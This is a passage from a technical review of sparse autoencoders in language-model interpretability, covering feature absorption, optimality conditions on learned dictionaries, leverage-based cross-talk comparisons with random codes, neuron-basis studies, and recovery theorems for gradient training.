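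It helps somewhat if the strengths of the features vary. Suppose a labrador's activation is s·a₁ + t·a₂, where s and t vary but are never negative. These activations fill a wedge between a₁ and a₂, and the edge farther from a₁ gives the direction of a₂. But activations lie near that edge only if some labradors are strongly "labrador" and hardly "dog". A penalty on the sum of the latents can also still favour the absorbed dictionary, because whenever s is at least t, the sum is s + 0.41t for that dictionary and s + t for the additive one.

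Training can slide from one dictionary to the other. Shi and colleagues describe a continuous path between them, along which the "dog" latent gradually fades on labradors while the "labrador" column tilts towards "dog". The reconstruction stays perfect throughout. If the columns keep length one, the sum of the latents on a labrador is

1 − δ + √(1 + δ²)

where δ runs from 0 (additive) to 1 (absorbed). The sum falls all the way from 2 to 1.41, so gradient descent meets no barrier on this path.

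### Absorption in trained autoencoders

Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues named this failure in *A is for Absorption* (2024) and produced it in a toy experiment. They trained an SAE with four latents on four features with perpendicular directions in 50 dimensions. One feature fired on 25% of inputs and the other three on 5% each. When all four fired independently, the SAE recovered them perfectly.

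The researchers then let one of the rare features fire only when the common feature did. The common feature's latent stopped firing on those inputs, and the rare feature's latent learned the sum of the two features' directions. The other two features were still recovered perfectly. The true dictionary had a coherence of zero and no superposition, so only the change in co-occurrence can explain the failure.

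Chanin and colleagues studied a real model, Gemma 2 2B, using the task of naming a word's first letter. They trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers that read a property from the model's activations, then looked for SAE latents that did the same job. One latent in layer 3 seemed to represent "starts with S", with an F1 score of 0.81 (F1 combines the rates of false alarms and misses, and 1 is perfect). But it didn't fire on "short".

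A latent for the word "short" fired instead. Its direction had a cosine of only 0.12 with the probe, about a fifth of the main latent's, but it fired about five times as strongly, so it contributed a similar amount in the probe's direction. Switching it off greatly reduced the model's preference for the letter S. Switching it off had no significant effect after the probe's direction had been removed from the latent.

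This experiment gives more information about the model than splitting does. The part of "short" that affected the answer lay along the "starts with S" direction, which the model also uses for other words. In this one latent of one SAE, the additive dictionary describes the model's behaviour better than the absorbed dictionary that the SAE learned.

To measure absorption more widely, Chanin and colleagues followed four steps for each letter.

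1. Find the latent, or the few latents, that best detect the letter.
2. Collect the words for which the probe gives the right letter but none of these latents fires.
3. For each such word, estimate how much each active latent contributes to the model's answer.
4. Count the word as absorbed if one latent contributes far more than any other and has a cosine above 0.025 with the probe.

The absorption rate is the number of absorbed words divided by the number of words the probe classifies correctly. Shi and colleagues report mean rates of up to about 0.35, with higher rates in wider and sparser SAEs. Chanin and colleagues also found absorption in SAEs for Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen2 0.5B.

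The cosine threshold is lenient, because in Gemma 2 2B's 2,304 dimensions about one random direction in nine would have a cosine above 0.025 with the probe. The requirement that one latent dominate is stricter, and it makes the method miss cases where several latents share the absorbed feature. Chanin and colleagues therefore consider their rates an underestimate, but Shi and colleagues note that there is no estimate of false positives. The measurements also cover only spelling, and they stop at layer 17, after which the model has moved the letter information to another token.

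### Why an optimal dictionary excludes hierarchies

Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, derives a condition that rules out hierarchical pairs of latents altogether. The analysis drops the encoder and assumes that every input gets its best possible code. The dictionary and the codes together minimise the average of

‖x − Dẑ − b′‖² + 2λ(ẑ₁ + ẑ₂ + …)

where the latents ẑᵢ are never negative, the columns dᵢ of D have length one, and λ sets the strength of the penalty.

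Consider an SAE that has learned the additive dictionary, with "labrador" firing only when "dog" does. A small change, of size ε, improves it.

1. On every input, lower the "dog" latent by ε times the "labrador" latent. The "dog" latent stays non-negative because it is always on when "labrador" is.
2. Add ε times the "dog" column to the "labrador" column. The reconstruction is now the same as before.
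3. Restore the "labrador" column to length one. If the two columns have cosine c, this raises the average "labrador" latent by about εc times its old value.

The change lowers the average sum of the latents by ε(1 − c) times the average "labrador" latent, which is an improvement unless the two columns are identical.

The outcome is different if "labrador" sometimes fires without "dog", with a strength of up to M. Step 1 would then make the "dog" latent negative on those inputs. The SAE can avoid this by raising "dog" by εM on every input and using the offset b′ to cancel the increase, but this adds εM to the penalty. The change does not improve on the additive dictionary if M is at least 1 − c times the average "labrador" latent.

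Dorrell's condition extends this reasoning to every pair of latents. Let uⱼ be latent j divided by its average over all inputs. Then for any two latents i and j,

smallest uⱼ while i is off ≤ 1 − dᵢ·dⱼ ≤ largest uⱼ while i is off

The full condition covers all latents at once. For each latent i, the list of values 1 − dᵢ·dⱼ must be a weighted average of the lists of uⱼ that occur while i is off. In a strict hierarchy where i is "dog" and j is "labrador", the largest uⱼ while i is off is zero, so the condition fails unless the cosine dᵢ·dⱼ is one.

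Splitting and absorption both solve the problem by making the latents mutually exclusive. For example, one latent fires for labradors and another for all other dogs. Dorrell shows that if a group of mutually exclusive latents is active on at most half of the inputs, the latents meet the condition whatever their directions are.

Dorrell tested the condition on an SAE with 24,576 latents, trained on layer 8 of GPT-2 small. On about 65,000 tokens of the web text used for training, about 3,700 latents were active on more than 0.5% of tokens. None of the 14 million ordered pairs of these latents violated the pairwise condition. Including rarer latents raised the number of pairs to 77 million, and none of those violated it either.

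This result is weaker than it looks, because rare latents pass the test easily. If "labrador" fires at strength 1 on one token in 500, its average activation is 0.002. With perpendicular columns, it passes if it fires at strength 0.002 without "dog" on a single token. The test therefore detects only perfect hierarchies, and a pair nested 99% of the time would pass.

When Dorrell applied the same SAE to layer 4 instead of layer 8, however, 146 pairs violated the condition. Some pairs also violated it on French and German Wikipedia and on code. One latent that responds to foreign words in English text fired so widely on French text that it was active whenever a latent for words like "as" and "like" was active. The two had almost never fired together on English text.

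The SAE objective should produce a dictionary without hierarchical pairs whether or not the model has hierarchies. Their absence suggests that training worked, but is little evidence about the true dictionary.

### One latent per ray

With enough latents available, splitting can go so far that an optimal dictionary never needs more than one active latent per input. Suppose two latents with different directions are active on one input, with strengths s and t. A single new latent along their sum could reproduce the same vector, and its strength would be the length of that sum, which is less than s + t.

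Inputs can share a latent only if they lie on the same ray from the offset b′. Dorrell shows that the smallest dictionary that reaches the global optimum has one latent for each ray needed to hit every data point more than λ from b′. Points within λ of b′ need no latent. In a two-dimensional example with cross-shaped data, a dictionary with 30 available latents used only four, one for each arm.

Almost all real activations presumably lie on different rays, so an unlimited dictionary would eventually become a list of its training examples. Practical SAEs are nowhere near this limit, since they have far fewer latents than training tokens. But the objective pushes them toward it as width grows, so finding more and finer latents in a wider SAE isn't evidence that the model has more and finer features.

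Splitting is weak evidence about the model's geometry, because the same objective splits two Gaussian clouds, perpendicular features that fire in a hierarchy and, in the limit, any cloud of data points. The high cosines between the resulting latents are also weak evidence. In the labrador example, absorption raised the cosine from 0 to 0.71 without any change in the model. Interventions such as the one on "short" are more informative, because they test which directions affect the model's output.

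Dorrell's analysis leaves out the encoder, and its condition is necessary but not sufficient for an optimum. Still, the toy experiment by Chanin and colleagues used an ordinary encoder and produced the predicted absorption.

### Relaxing the supports instead of the directions

Smoothed analysis lets an adversary choose the feature directions and then perturbs them, but the tensor method also needs features that fire independently. *Towards Learning Sparsely Used Dictionaries with Arbitrary Supports* (Awasthi and Vijayaraghavan, 2018) instead relaxes the assumptions about each input's support, the set of features active on it. In its semirandom model, a small fraction β of the inputs have random supports. An adversary sees these and then chooses the supports of all the other inputs, with at most k features active on each. In the simplest version, each active feature then gets a strength of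 +1 or −1 at random.

The adversary could make "labrador" occur with "dog" on nearly every input. Methods that rely on averages alone then fail, because the adversary's inputs dominate the averages. Awasthi and Vijayaraghavan instead take candidate directions from weighted averages of the inputs, test each one, and discard those that fail. If a candidate v is a true feature direction, |v·x| is close to one when that feature is active and close to zero otherwise, so a histogram of |v·x| over many inputs has two peaks, whichever combinations of features the adversary chose.

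The two peaks appear only if the other features barely overlap with v, so the theorem requires the same low coherence as the algorithm of Arora, Ge and Moitra, with all cosines at most μ/√n. It also limits k to about √n, divided by powers of μ and other factors. For GPT-2 small, √n is about 28, and even the two smallest SAEs of Leask and colleagues had more active latents than that, with 35 to 40 on an average token. If all supports are random, the same paper raises the limit to roughly n^(2/3), or 84, before dividing by similar factors.

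Whether a hierarchy meets the requirement on cosines depends on how we list its features. The additive dictionary can meet it, since its directions may be perpendicular. In the absorbed dictionary, a cosine of 0.71 means that μ is about 20, so the limit of 28/20 allows only one active feature. The histogram test could also reject a correct direction, because with "dog" as the candidate, labradors create a third peak between zero and one.

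The additive dictionary has a different problem. Awasthi and Vijayaraghavan also study when the data determine the dictionary, regardless of computing time. For strengths of ±1, they show that the data do so if A nearly preserves the lengths of sparse vectors and every three features occur together on at least a small fraction of inputs. They also prove that it isn't enough for every two features to occur together.

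A small example shows why pairs are not enough. Take four perpendicular features a₁ to a₄, and let exactly two be active on each input, with every pair equally common. Now replace them with

½(a₁ + a₂ + a₃ + a₄)
½(a₁ + a₂ − a₃ − a₄)
½(a₁ − a₂ + a₃ − a₄)
½(a₁ − a₂ − a₃ + a₄)

The sum of the first two new directions is a₁ + a₂, and their difference is a₃ + a₄. The other pairs work the same way, so both dictionaries produce the same 24 activations, equally often. As in the labrador example, the new dictionary has the form AT with a fixed T, so moving the original directions doesn't remove the ambiguity. An input with three active features would remove it, because writing a₁ + a₂ + a₃ requires all four new directions.

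Sibling concepts violate the condition on triples. Breeds of dog, like days of the week, exclude one another within a single token. A later token in a sentence about three breeds might carry all three features, but nobody has shown that every set of three siblings occurs together somewhere. When the condition fails, the theorem gives no guarantee, but the answer isn't necessarily ambiguous. If each sibling sometimes occurs alone, the activation on those inputs points straight along that sibling's direction.

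The random signs also favor the additive dictionary over the absorbed one, an effect that real text may not have. With random signs, a₁ − a₂ occurs as often as a₁ + a₂. If the absorbed dictionary's second column stays at a₁ + a₂, it can produce a₁ − a₂ only with strengths of 2 and −1, but the model allows only ±1. If "dog" and "labrador" are instead either present or absent, with no signs, a₁ − a₂ never occurs and the absorbed dictionary fits every input.

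## How trained dictionaries compare with random ones

Comparing a trained SAE's decoder with a random matrix of the same shape is useful because a random dictionary easily meets the tensor method's main condition. For 4,096 random directions in 768 dimensions, the smallest singular value of their tensor squares is about 0.88. Directions in trained decoders overlap somewhat more than random ones. But most published figures are averages over many latents, which a few degenerate groups would barely change.

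### Leverage and cross-talk

Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026), in *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic*, compare dictionaries by how well a linear readout works. To read feature i from an activation, choose a vector g with g·aᵢ = 1 and compute g·x. Any other active feature j adds g·aⱼ times its own strength to the reading, and this error is cross-talk. With more features than dimensions, no choice of g removes all of it. The smallest possible sum of (g·aⱼ)² over all the other features is

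1/hᵢ − 1, where hᵢ = aᵢᵀ(AAᵀ)⁻¹aᵢ

The number hᵢ is the feature's leverage, the same score that Ivanov and colleagues used in their proof about perpendicular blocks. It lies between 0 and 1, and it is low when the other features can add up to aᵢ with small coefficients. The squares of those coefficients always sum to at least hᵢ/(1 − hᵢ). A feature perpendicular to all others has leverage 1 and no cross-talk. In the toy model's blocks, each corner of a triangle has leverage 2/3 and therefore cross-talk 1/2, while each member of an opposite pair has leverage 1/2 and therefore cross-talk 1.

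The leverages of all m features add up to n, so their average is n/m. Total cross-talk is lowest when every feature has exactly this average leverage. Borobia and colleagues divide a dictionary's cross-talk by that lowest value:

R = n/(m(m − n)) · (1/h₁ + … + 1/hₘ − m)

The ratio R is 1 if leverage is perfectly even and larger otherwise. A random dictionary spreads its leverage almost evenly, so its R is also near 1. An R near 1 therefore doesn't show that training finds efficient arrangements, although earlier work took it as a sign of this.

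### Forty released matrices

Borobia and colleagues computed R for 40 released matrices from five model families. The matrices have 576 to 4,096 dimensions and 4.5 to 85.3 columns per dimension. Twenty-four are SAE decoders, and the other 16 come from the MLP blocks of LFM2.5-350M, a language model that combines convolution with attention. Each neuron in an MLP block computes one number and adds a fixed vector, scaled by that number, to the activation. These fixed vectors are the columns of the 16 matrices. The researchers scaled every column to length one before measuring anything.

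| Dictionaries | Ratio R | Spread of leverage (standard deviation ÷ mean) |
|---|---|---|
| 7 random codes with matching shapes | 1.0000–1.0005 | 0.005–0.020 |
| SAEs on a randomly initialised model, 10 layers | 1.0038–1.0065 | 0.060–0.078 |
| 40 released matrices | 1.0055–1.2018 | 0.090–0.469 |

All 40 dictionaries have more cross-talk than a random code of the same shape, but the difference is modest. The highest R is 1.2018, at layer 17 of Qwen3-8B. Because R is a ratio of squared cross-talk, this means that cross-talk there is typically about 10% larger than in a random code. The same model's last layer has an R of only 1.0178. Width affects R much less than the choice of layer does. On one layer of Pythia-160M, SAEs with 5.3, 42.7 and 85.3 latents per dimension had R values of 1.067, 1.075 and 1.073.

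Low leverage also limits how many features a simple detector can cope with at once. Suppose features are either on or off, and a detector for feature i compares one weighted sum of the activation's coordinates with a threshold. Such a detector is an affine rule. If hᵢ is at most 1/2, no affine rule can be right on every input with up to k active features once

k ≥ 1 + √((m − 1)hᵢ/(1 − hᵢ))

For 65,536 latents in 4,096 dimensions, a latent of average leverage reaches this limit at 68 active features, and one with a quarter of the average leverage reaches it at 34. In all 40 matrices, some feature reaches its limit with 4 to 40 fewer active features than in the matching random code. These limits range from 13 to 45 active features.

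The formula guarantees failure above the limit but doesn't guarantee success below it, so Borobia and colleagues overstate the result when they describe a random code as still safe at levels where a released dictionary has already failed. In their experiments with 800 random directions in 400 dimensions, at least one feature became undetectable when 9 were active, although the formula guarantees failure only at about 30. Failure in this analysis also means failure on the least favourable combination of features, which may never occur in text. The limit and R both depend only on leverage, so their agreement isn't independent confirmation.

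### Where the excess comes from

Fitting an SAE might produce uneven leverage on any data. To test this, Borobia and colleagues compared two suites of SAEs from the research group EleutherAI, one trained on SmolLM2-135M and the other on a randomly initialised copy of it. Both suites used the same training recipe, text and ten layers. In every layer, the SAE for the trained model had the higher ratio. The trained model's lowest ratio, 1.0105, was above the random copy's highest, 1.0065.

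So most of the excess reflects something that the model learned. The random copy gives each token a random vector, so its dictionary, if it has one, is probably close to random too. Its SAEs still don't match a purely random code, which suggests that fitting an SAE adds a little unevenness. This could account for the whole excess in the least uneven of the 40 matrices, at 1.0055. The comparison rests on a single pair of models, the only such pair that Borobia and colleagues know of.

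Some trained dictionaries do better than random ones. Borobia and colleagues also trained 400 small networks to compute with more features than they had neurons, and found that the loss function mattered most. Networks trained on the fourth power of the error had ratios of at most 1.0006. In 400 dimensions, an affine rule could detect every feature in these networks with up to 10 active, compared with 8 for a random code. Networks trained on the squared error had ratios between 18.6 and 32.3 because some of their columns became much shorter than the rest, and their worst feature was undetectable with only two features active.

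### Overlap among latents that fire together

R covers every latent in a dictionary, including latents that never fire together. Nelson and colleagues measured only overlaps that can interfere on real inputs. They trained SAEs with 4,096 latents on layer 12 of Pythia-160M, where n = 768, and allowed k = 40 active latents per input. For each input, they took the 2k = 80 latents with the largest encoder outputs, before the encoder discards all but 40. This set includes the active latents and those that the encoder could most easily confuse with them.

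Their score measures how far the columns in this set S are from perpendicular. Take the table of inner products between the columns, subtract one from each of its eigenvalues, and average the squares. Since every column has length one, the score equals

(1/2k) · Σ (dᵢ·dⱼ)², summed over all i ≠ j in S

In other words, add up each latent's squared cosines with the other 79, then average over the 80 latents.

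The value for a random dictionary follows from symmetry. The squared coordinates of a random unit vector add up to one, and no coordinate differs from the others on average, so each has an expected square of 1/n. The expected squared cosine with any fixed direction is therefore also 1/n. Each latent has 2k − 1 partners in the set, which gives

(2k − 1)/n = 79/768 ≈ 0.103

Nelson and colleagues also trained SAEs on synthetic data from a random dictionary of this shape, and these SAEs scored between 0.098 and 0.106. The Pythia SAE scored 0.183, or 1.8 times the random value. An SAE of the same shape for the vision model DINOv2 scored 0.163.

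Adding the score to the training loss as a penalty lowered Pythia's value to 0.114. That doesn't mean Pythia's own features are nearly random, because the penalty can hide real clustering. In another synthetic test, where the true dictionary consisted of clusters, the SAE that reconstructed the data best scored 0.230. An SAE with the same penalty but a simpler encoder scored 0.095, below the random value.

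The score also bears on the tensor method, because it is the average row sum of the off-diagonal entries in the Gram matrix of the tensor squares. By Gershgorin's theorem, the smallest eigenvalue of that matrix is at least one minus the largest such row sum. If all 80 latents had a row sum of 0.183, the least singular value of their tensor squares would be at least √(1 − 0.183), or about 0.90.

However, the published score is only the average row sum. In a set with the average score, up to 14 of the 80 latents could have row sums of one or more. The other 66 must have linearly independent tensor squares, but some of the 14 could still be exact duplicates. Pythia's excess of 0.08 over the random value could come from slightly larger cosines throughout, typically 0.048 instead of 0.036, which would leave the tensor squares linearly independent. It could also come from about three pairs of exactly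 parallel or opposite latents, since each pair adds 2/80 to the score, and the tensor squares would then be linearly dependent.

### Clusters, spectra and average overlaps

The arrangement of the whole set of directions also shows structure. In *The Geometry of Concepts*, Li, Michaud and colleagues (2024) found that SAE latents that fire together tend to point in similar directions, far more than they would in a random arrangement. Latents for mathematics and code, for example, occupy a region of their own. The directions also spread unevenly over the available dimensions. The eigenvalues that describe this spread follow a power law, which is steepest in the middle layers. This fits the Qwen models, where Borobia and colleagues found the highest cross-talk ratios in the middle layers, but they did not find the same order in the other model families.

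An uneven spectrum reduces the number of dimensions that the features effectively use, but the tensor method can tolerate a large reduction. Random directions in 432 dimensions would reproduce Pythia's score of 0.183. By the earlier estimate for random dictionaries, the tensor squares of 4,096 such directions have a least singular value of about 0.79, not far below 0.88. This value would fall to 0.1 only if the directions were confined to about 100 dimensions. In 90 dimensions, the 4,096 tensor squares would be linearly dependent, because their space would have only 4,095 dimensions.

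Li and colleagues also found small groups of directions that form parallelograms, such as man, woman, king and queen. Even exact parallelograms don't harm the tensor method. The four directions in a parallelogram span only three dimensions, but any three of them are linearly independent, so they pass Kruskal's test for the same reason as the tetrahedron. Clusters could be a more serious problem, depending on whether their members have private components.

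Other measurements look more like a random arrangement. In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) built a toy model in which the squared overlaps between feature vectors shrink in inverse proportion to n. They found that four families of open language models match the toy model's predictions. For the language models, they used the output vectors, one for each token, so these overlaps don't depend on an SAE.

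Random vectors in n dimensions have an average squared cosine of 1/n, but the average also falls roughly in inverse proportion to n for very regular arrangements. When the features form n perpendicular pairs of opposite vectors, for example, the average over all pairs of features is 1/(2n − 1). This arrangement is the toy model's most degenerate shape, yet it would pass this test of randomness.

### Degenerate groups behind a good average

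Borobia and colleagues give an extreme example of the same problem: a dictionary that lists each of n perpendicular directions several times. Leverage is perfectly even, so R is exactly 1, slightly better than for a random code. Yet no method can determine which copy of a direction is active, and the least singular value of the tensor squares is zero. If every direction appears twice and we reverse one copy, we get the toy model's opposite pairs, which also have a ratio of exactly 1.

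Looking at individual leverages instead of R wouldn't help much. In a dictionary with 16 latents per dimension, a typical latent has leverage 1/16. Adding an exact copy of it lowers its leverage only to 1/17, because so many other latents already share its dimensions. Leverage also stays the same under any invertible linear change of coordinates, however much that change squeezes the directions together. Borobia and colleagues therefore caution that leverage doesn't measure numerical conditioning or robustness to noise.

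Unused latents distort these figures too. A latent that never fires has no effect on what the SAE computes, but its decoder column still changes the leverage of every other latent. Borobia and colleagues expect this distortion to matter most in the widest dictionaries. It could partly explain why, in the Pythia SAEs, the spread of leverage grew from 0.276 to 0.469 with width while R hardly changed.

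### Opposite latents that the autoencoder creates

Some degenerate groups in learned dictionaries come from the SAE itself. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (Sun et al., 2025) reports that many dense latents, which typically fire on 10% to 50% of tokens, come in pairs with nearly opposite decoder columns and nearly opposite encoder weights.

Each latent's score is the largest product of its decoder cosine similarity and encoder cosine similarity with any one other latent. Most dense latents scored above 0.9, especially those that fire on more than 30% of tokens. The pattern held in GPT-2 and Gemma, in several layers, and for both TopK and JumpReLU SAEs (JumpReLU sets every value below a learned threshold to zero).

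Dorrell explains these pairs with the simplest case, an SAE that encodes a single number x. The reconstruction is an offset b′ plus or minus a latent, and the penalty is proportional to the average size of the latents. If the penalty is light enough for the reconstruction to be nearly exact, the best offset is the median of x, because it minimises the average distance from b′ to x.

Suppose x is 0 on 60% of inputs, 1 on 20% and 2 on 20%. The median is 0, so with the offset set there, every other value lies above it and one latent is enough. If x is instead 0 on 40% of inputs, and 1, 2 and 3 on 20% each, the median is 1. With the offset at 1, one latent has to raise the reconstruction for the values 2 and 3, and another has to lower it for 0. The average sum of the latents is 1.0, compared with 1.2 for an offset of 0 and a single latent.

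In general, a variable gets one latent if it takes its lowest value on more than half of all inputs, and two opposite latents otherwise. Dorrell proves that a third latent is never needed, even if a few inputs form a distant cluster. Dense latents fire on at most 50% of tokens because at most half of the inputs can lie strictly on one side of the median.

Sun and colleagues found that the pairs disappear when the SAE allows negative latents. One latent can then cover both sides of the offset. This supports Dorrell's explanation, but it doesn't prove that the model uses only one feature there, because such an SAE would also merge two opposite features that never occur together.

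Opposite pairs probably don't explain Pythia's extra overlap. Nelson and colleagues allowed negative latents, which removes an SAE's need for opposite pairs, and the score stayed at 0.183.

### Measuring the tensor squares directly

Cross-talk ratios and average overlaps are indirect measures, because the smoothed guarantees depend on the least singular value of the tensor squares. Pairs of dense latents that point in nearly opposite directions limit how large this value can be. If Sun and colleagues' score for a pair is 0.9, the cosine between its decoder vectors is at least 0.9 in size. The least singular value of the two latents' tensor squares is then at most √(1 − 0.9²), or about 0.44, and adding other latents can only lower it. A dictionary with such a pair therefore has a least singular value well below the random value of 0.88.

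Computing the exact value for a released SAE requires access to the language model only to find out which latents are in use.

1. Run the SAE on a sample of text, discard latents that never fire, and scale the remaining decoder columns to length one.
2. Compute the table G with entries (dᵢ·dⱼ)². The square root of its smallest eigenvalue is the least singular value of the tensor squares. For 4,096 latents, G has 17 million entries, which an ordinary computer can handle.
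3. For each latent, compute 1/√((G⁻¹)ᵢᵢ). This is the length of the part of its tensor square that lies outside the span of all the others, the same length that the smoothed proof bounds from below. If G is singular, measure that part by least squares instead.
4. Repeat the calculation for random directions of the same shape, and for random directions with the same uneven spectrum. The difference between the two shows what the spectrum costs, and any further loss in the trained decoder comes from local groups.
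5. Repeat it for SAEs trained from other random seeds, with negative latents allowed, and on a randomly initialised copy of the model.

Larger dictionaries need a different method for step 2, because G would have 17 billion entries for 131,072 latents. Iterative eigenvalue methods never need the whole table, only its product with a vector v. The i-th entry of that product is

dᵢᵀ(v₁d₁d₁ᵀ + … + vₘdₘdₘᵀ)dᵢ

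The matrix in the brackets has only n × n entries.

The lengths in step 3 are more informative than the least singular value, because one redundant pair can bring that value to zero even if every other latent is well separated. The lengths also show which latents are responsible. If 20 latents out of 4,096 have lengths near zero and turn out to be dense opposite pairs, merging each pair should fix most of the problem. If thousands of latents have short lengths, the problem is in the dictionary as a whole.

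A least singular value below about 0.0006 would be a practical obstacle, because even the crude sample count used earlier, one over the fourth power of that value, would exceed a corpus of ten trillion tokens. Double-precision arithmetic can resolve much smaller values.

A good result for D would not guarantee a good result for A. In the toy experiment described earlier, one latent was the best match for both members of an opposite pair, so the learned dictionary looked better than the true one. Step 5 can reveal structure that the SAE adds, but not structure that every SAE misses.

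### When features are single neurons

Some studies from 2026 suggest that researchers may not have to infer all of the feature directions. Each neuron in an MLP block is one coordinate of the hidden activation, so if each feature corresponds to one neuron, the dictionary is the set of coordinate axes. Its coherence is zero. The tensor squares of the axes are perpendicular, and the matrix they form has a least singular value of 1. This dictionary is extremely structured, but it is easier to work with than a random one.

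Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that MLP neurons are as sparse a basis as SAE latents, and used neurons to trace how a model computes its answers. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata went further, arguing as a working hypothesis that researchers had misread the classic evidence for superposition. He argues that architectural problems in the image model InceptionV1 made its later neurons look like arbitrary mixtures. With ordinary architectural improvements and no change in model size or training data, 99% to 100% of the neurons in the last layer became easy to interpret.

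Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neuron poles in language models have one main function. Each neuron has two poles, one for positive activations and one for negative.

The Anthropic study *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examined what neurons add to a model's output. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases. A neuron can still have more than one use. For example, one neuron in Llama 3.1 8B adds the word "John" both for the password cracker John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel.

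It is less clear how few neurons a model needs on each token. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which sends each token to a small selection of its MLP sub-blocks. When they zeroed all but the strongest 320 of the 4,096 neurons in the selected sub-blocks, the model's loss rose by only 2.9%.

inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, applied the same limit of 2.9% to 23 open models. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons, falling from 37.9% to 21.5% in the Gemma 3 family. But the number needed per token rose, and the largest Gemma 3 model needed about twenty times as many as the smallest. With a fifth or more of the neurons active, the activations are much denser than SAE codes, which typically use a few dozen latents out of thousands.

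A neuron adds a positive or negative multiple of a single output vector w. If its positive and negative activations represent different features, those features have exactly opposite directions, w and −w. The architecture ties the two directions together, so training can't perturb them separately, and no smoothed guarantee can apply. This isn't a problem if we can read the neuron directly, because the sign of its activation shows which of the two features is active.

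Using neurons as features therefore avoids the recovery problem without meeting the conditions for solving it, but only within the MLP block. The main activation passed between layers usually has several times fewer dimensions than the block has neurons, so the neurons' output vectors overlap there. Researchers can still read those vectors off the weights, as Borobia and colleagues did for LFM2.5-350M, where the last two layers had ratios of 1.0083 and 1.0240. But token embeddings and attention also write to that activation, and a list of neurons doesn't include the feature directions they use.

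## Whether the guarantees reach sparse autoencoders as they are trained

A smoothed guarantee applies only to the algorithm it was proved for. The tensor method works from averages over many activations, whereas gradient descent trains an SAE to reconstruct activations one at a time. Even if a dictionary met every condition of the tensor theorem, we could not infer from it how well an SAE would recover that dictionary.

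If A is smoothed and the features are independent, the tensor method can recover A from the activations, so they must contain enough information to determine it. That remains true when an SAE is trained on them, but the SAE may still miss A because its loss is lowest at a different dictionary, because gradient descent gets stuck before reaching A, or because the encoder can't compute the right codes.

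### Theorems about gradient training

No one seems to have proved that SAE training, or any other gradient-based dictionary learning, succeeds on smoothed dictionaries. Such a theorem would be false if it let features occur together in arbitrary ways, at least for SAEs with a sparsity penalty, because in the "dog" and "labrador" example the penalty favours the absorbed dictionary however we shift the two directions.

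The nearest results assume more about A. *Subgradient Descent Learns Orthogonal Dictionaries* (Bai, Jiang and Sun, 2018) proves recovery from a random start, but only for perpendicular directions, which rules out superposition. *A Study of the Mathematics of Deep Learning* (2021) covers overcomplete dictionaries and shows that the expected gradient of an autoencoder's squared error is close to zero near the true dictionary. It leaves open whether training gets there from a random start.

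Chen, Sheen and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs*, come closest, with a recovery theorem for an SAE training algorithm. Their proof simplifies the SAE considerably. It fixes every latent's offset b at the same negative value, trains only the weights, and lets the scale of the decoder's output shrink to zero. In that limit the latents stop interacting, and each weight vector w, kept at length one, separately climbs

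E[(w·x) φ(w·x + b)]

where φ is a smooth version of the ReLU. Because b is negative, mostly large values of w·x count. Each latent therefore looks for a direction along which activations are occasionally very large, which is also roughly what a large fourth cumulant indicates. The algorithm is arguably as close to a tensor method as to an ordinary SAE, whose latents compete to explain the same activation.

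The theorem assumes that every coordinate of every feature direction is drawn independently from a Gaussian. This is an average-case assumption, and the proof relies on it to show that w·x stays approximately Gaussian during training. In a smoothed dictionary with ρ = 0.1, the adversary's pattern supplies about 99% of each direction's squared length, so this argument no longer works.

The theorem also restricts how often features occur together. Among the inputs where one feature is active, any other feature may be active on only a small fraction, well below 1/√m, where m is the number of features. For 4,096 features, 1/√m is 1.6%, and for 131,072 it is 0.3%. "Dog" and "labrador" break this limit, because "dog" is active on every input where "labrador" is. In an experiment with 256 features in 48 dimensions, the share of recovered features fell sharply as this co-occurrence fraction approached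 1/√256, or about 6%, so the limit isn't just an artefact of the proof.

### A condition that favours structure

Other theorems concern where the SAE's loss is lowest rather than the path of training. Cui, Zhang and colleagues prove in *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) that the true dictionary minimises the loss if the features are extremely sparse and no two feature directions have a positive dot product. Their SAE uses a ReLU, has no offsets or sparsity penalty, and uses the same weights for encoding and decoding.

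The proof relies on extreme sparsity, which makes inputs with several active features rare enough to ignore. When only one feature is active, the ReLU sets every other latent to zero, and the reconstruction is exact.

At most 2n directions can satisfy this condition, and they reach that limit only when they form n mutually perpendicular pairs of opposites, as we saw for the toy models. The released matrices that Borobia and colleagues measured have between 4.5 and 85.3 columns per dimension, so none of them can satisfy it. Large random dictionaries can't either, since about half of all pairs of random directions have a positive dot product.

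Even a dictionary that satisfies the theorem's condition stops satisfying it when perturbed. Suppose 1,536 features form opposite pairs in 768 dimensions, and we shift each one by ρ = 0.1. About half of the dot products that were zero become positive, typically by about 0.005. This adds a squared error of only about 2% of the feature's squared strength. The shift lets a tensor method separate the pairs, but this theorem no longer applies to the dictionary.

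For a fully random dictionary, the true directions are a very poor solution for this kind of SAE. With 4,096 directions in 768 dimensions, one active feature activates about half of the other latents. The reconstruction is about 3.7 times too long, and its squared error is nearly ten times the feature's squared strength, so an SAE that always returned zero would do better. An offset of about −0.2 on every latent would keep the unwanted ones at zero. A TopK rule with k = 1 would also do this, because a unit vector has a larger dot product with itself than with any other unit vector. The preference for obtuse angles therefore comes from this architecture.

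Cui and colleagues also tested the effect of sparsity on synthetic data with 200 features in 20 dimensions, where at most 40 directions could meet their theorem's condition. Each latent still responded to fewer features as the features became sparser. Sparsity therefore probably helps even when the condition isn't met, unless the toy network that produced the data had dropped most of its features.

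They further claim that the minimum is unique, up to reordering, when the SAE has exactly as many latents as there are features. Their proof works through the case of two perpendicular features, but the claim fails for three. Consider latents with the weights

w₁ = (−a₁ + a₂ + a₃)/√2
w₂ = (a₁ − a₂ + a₃)/√2
w₃ = (a₁ + a₂ − a₃)/√2

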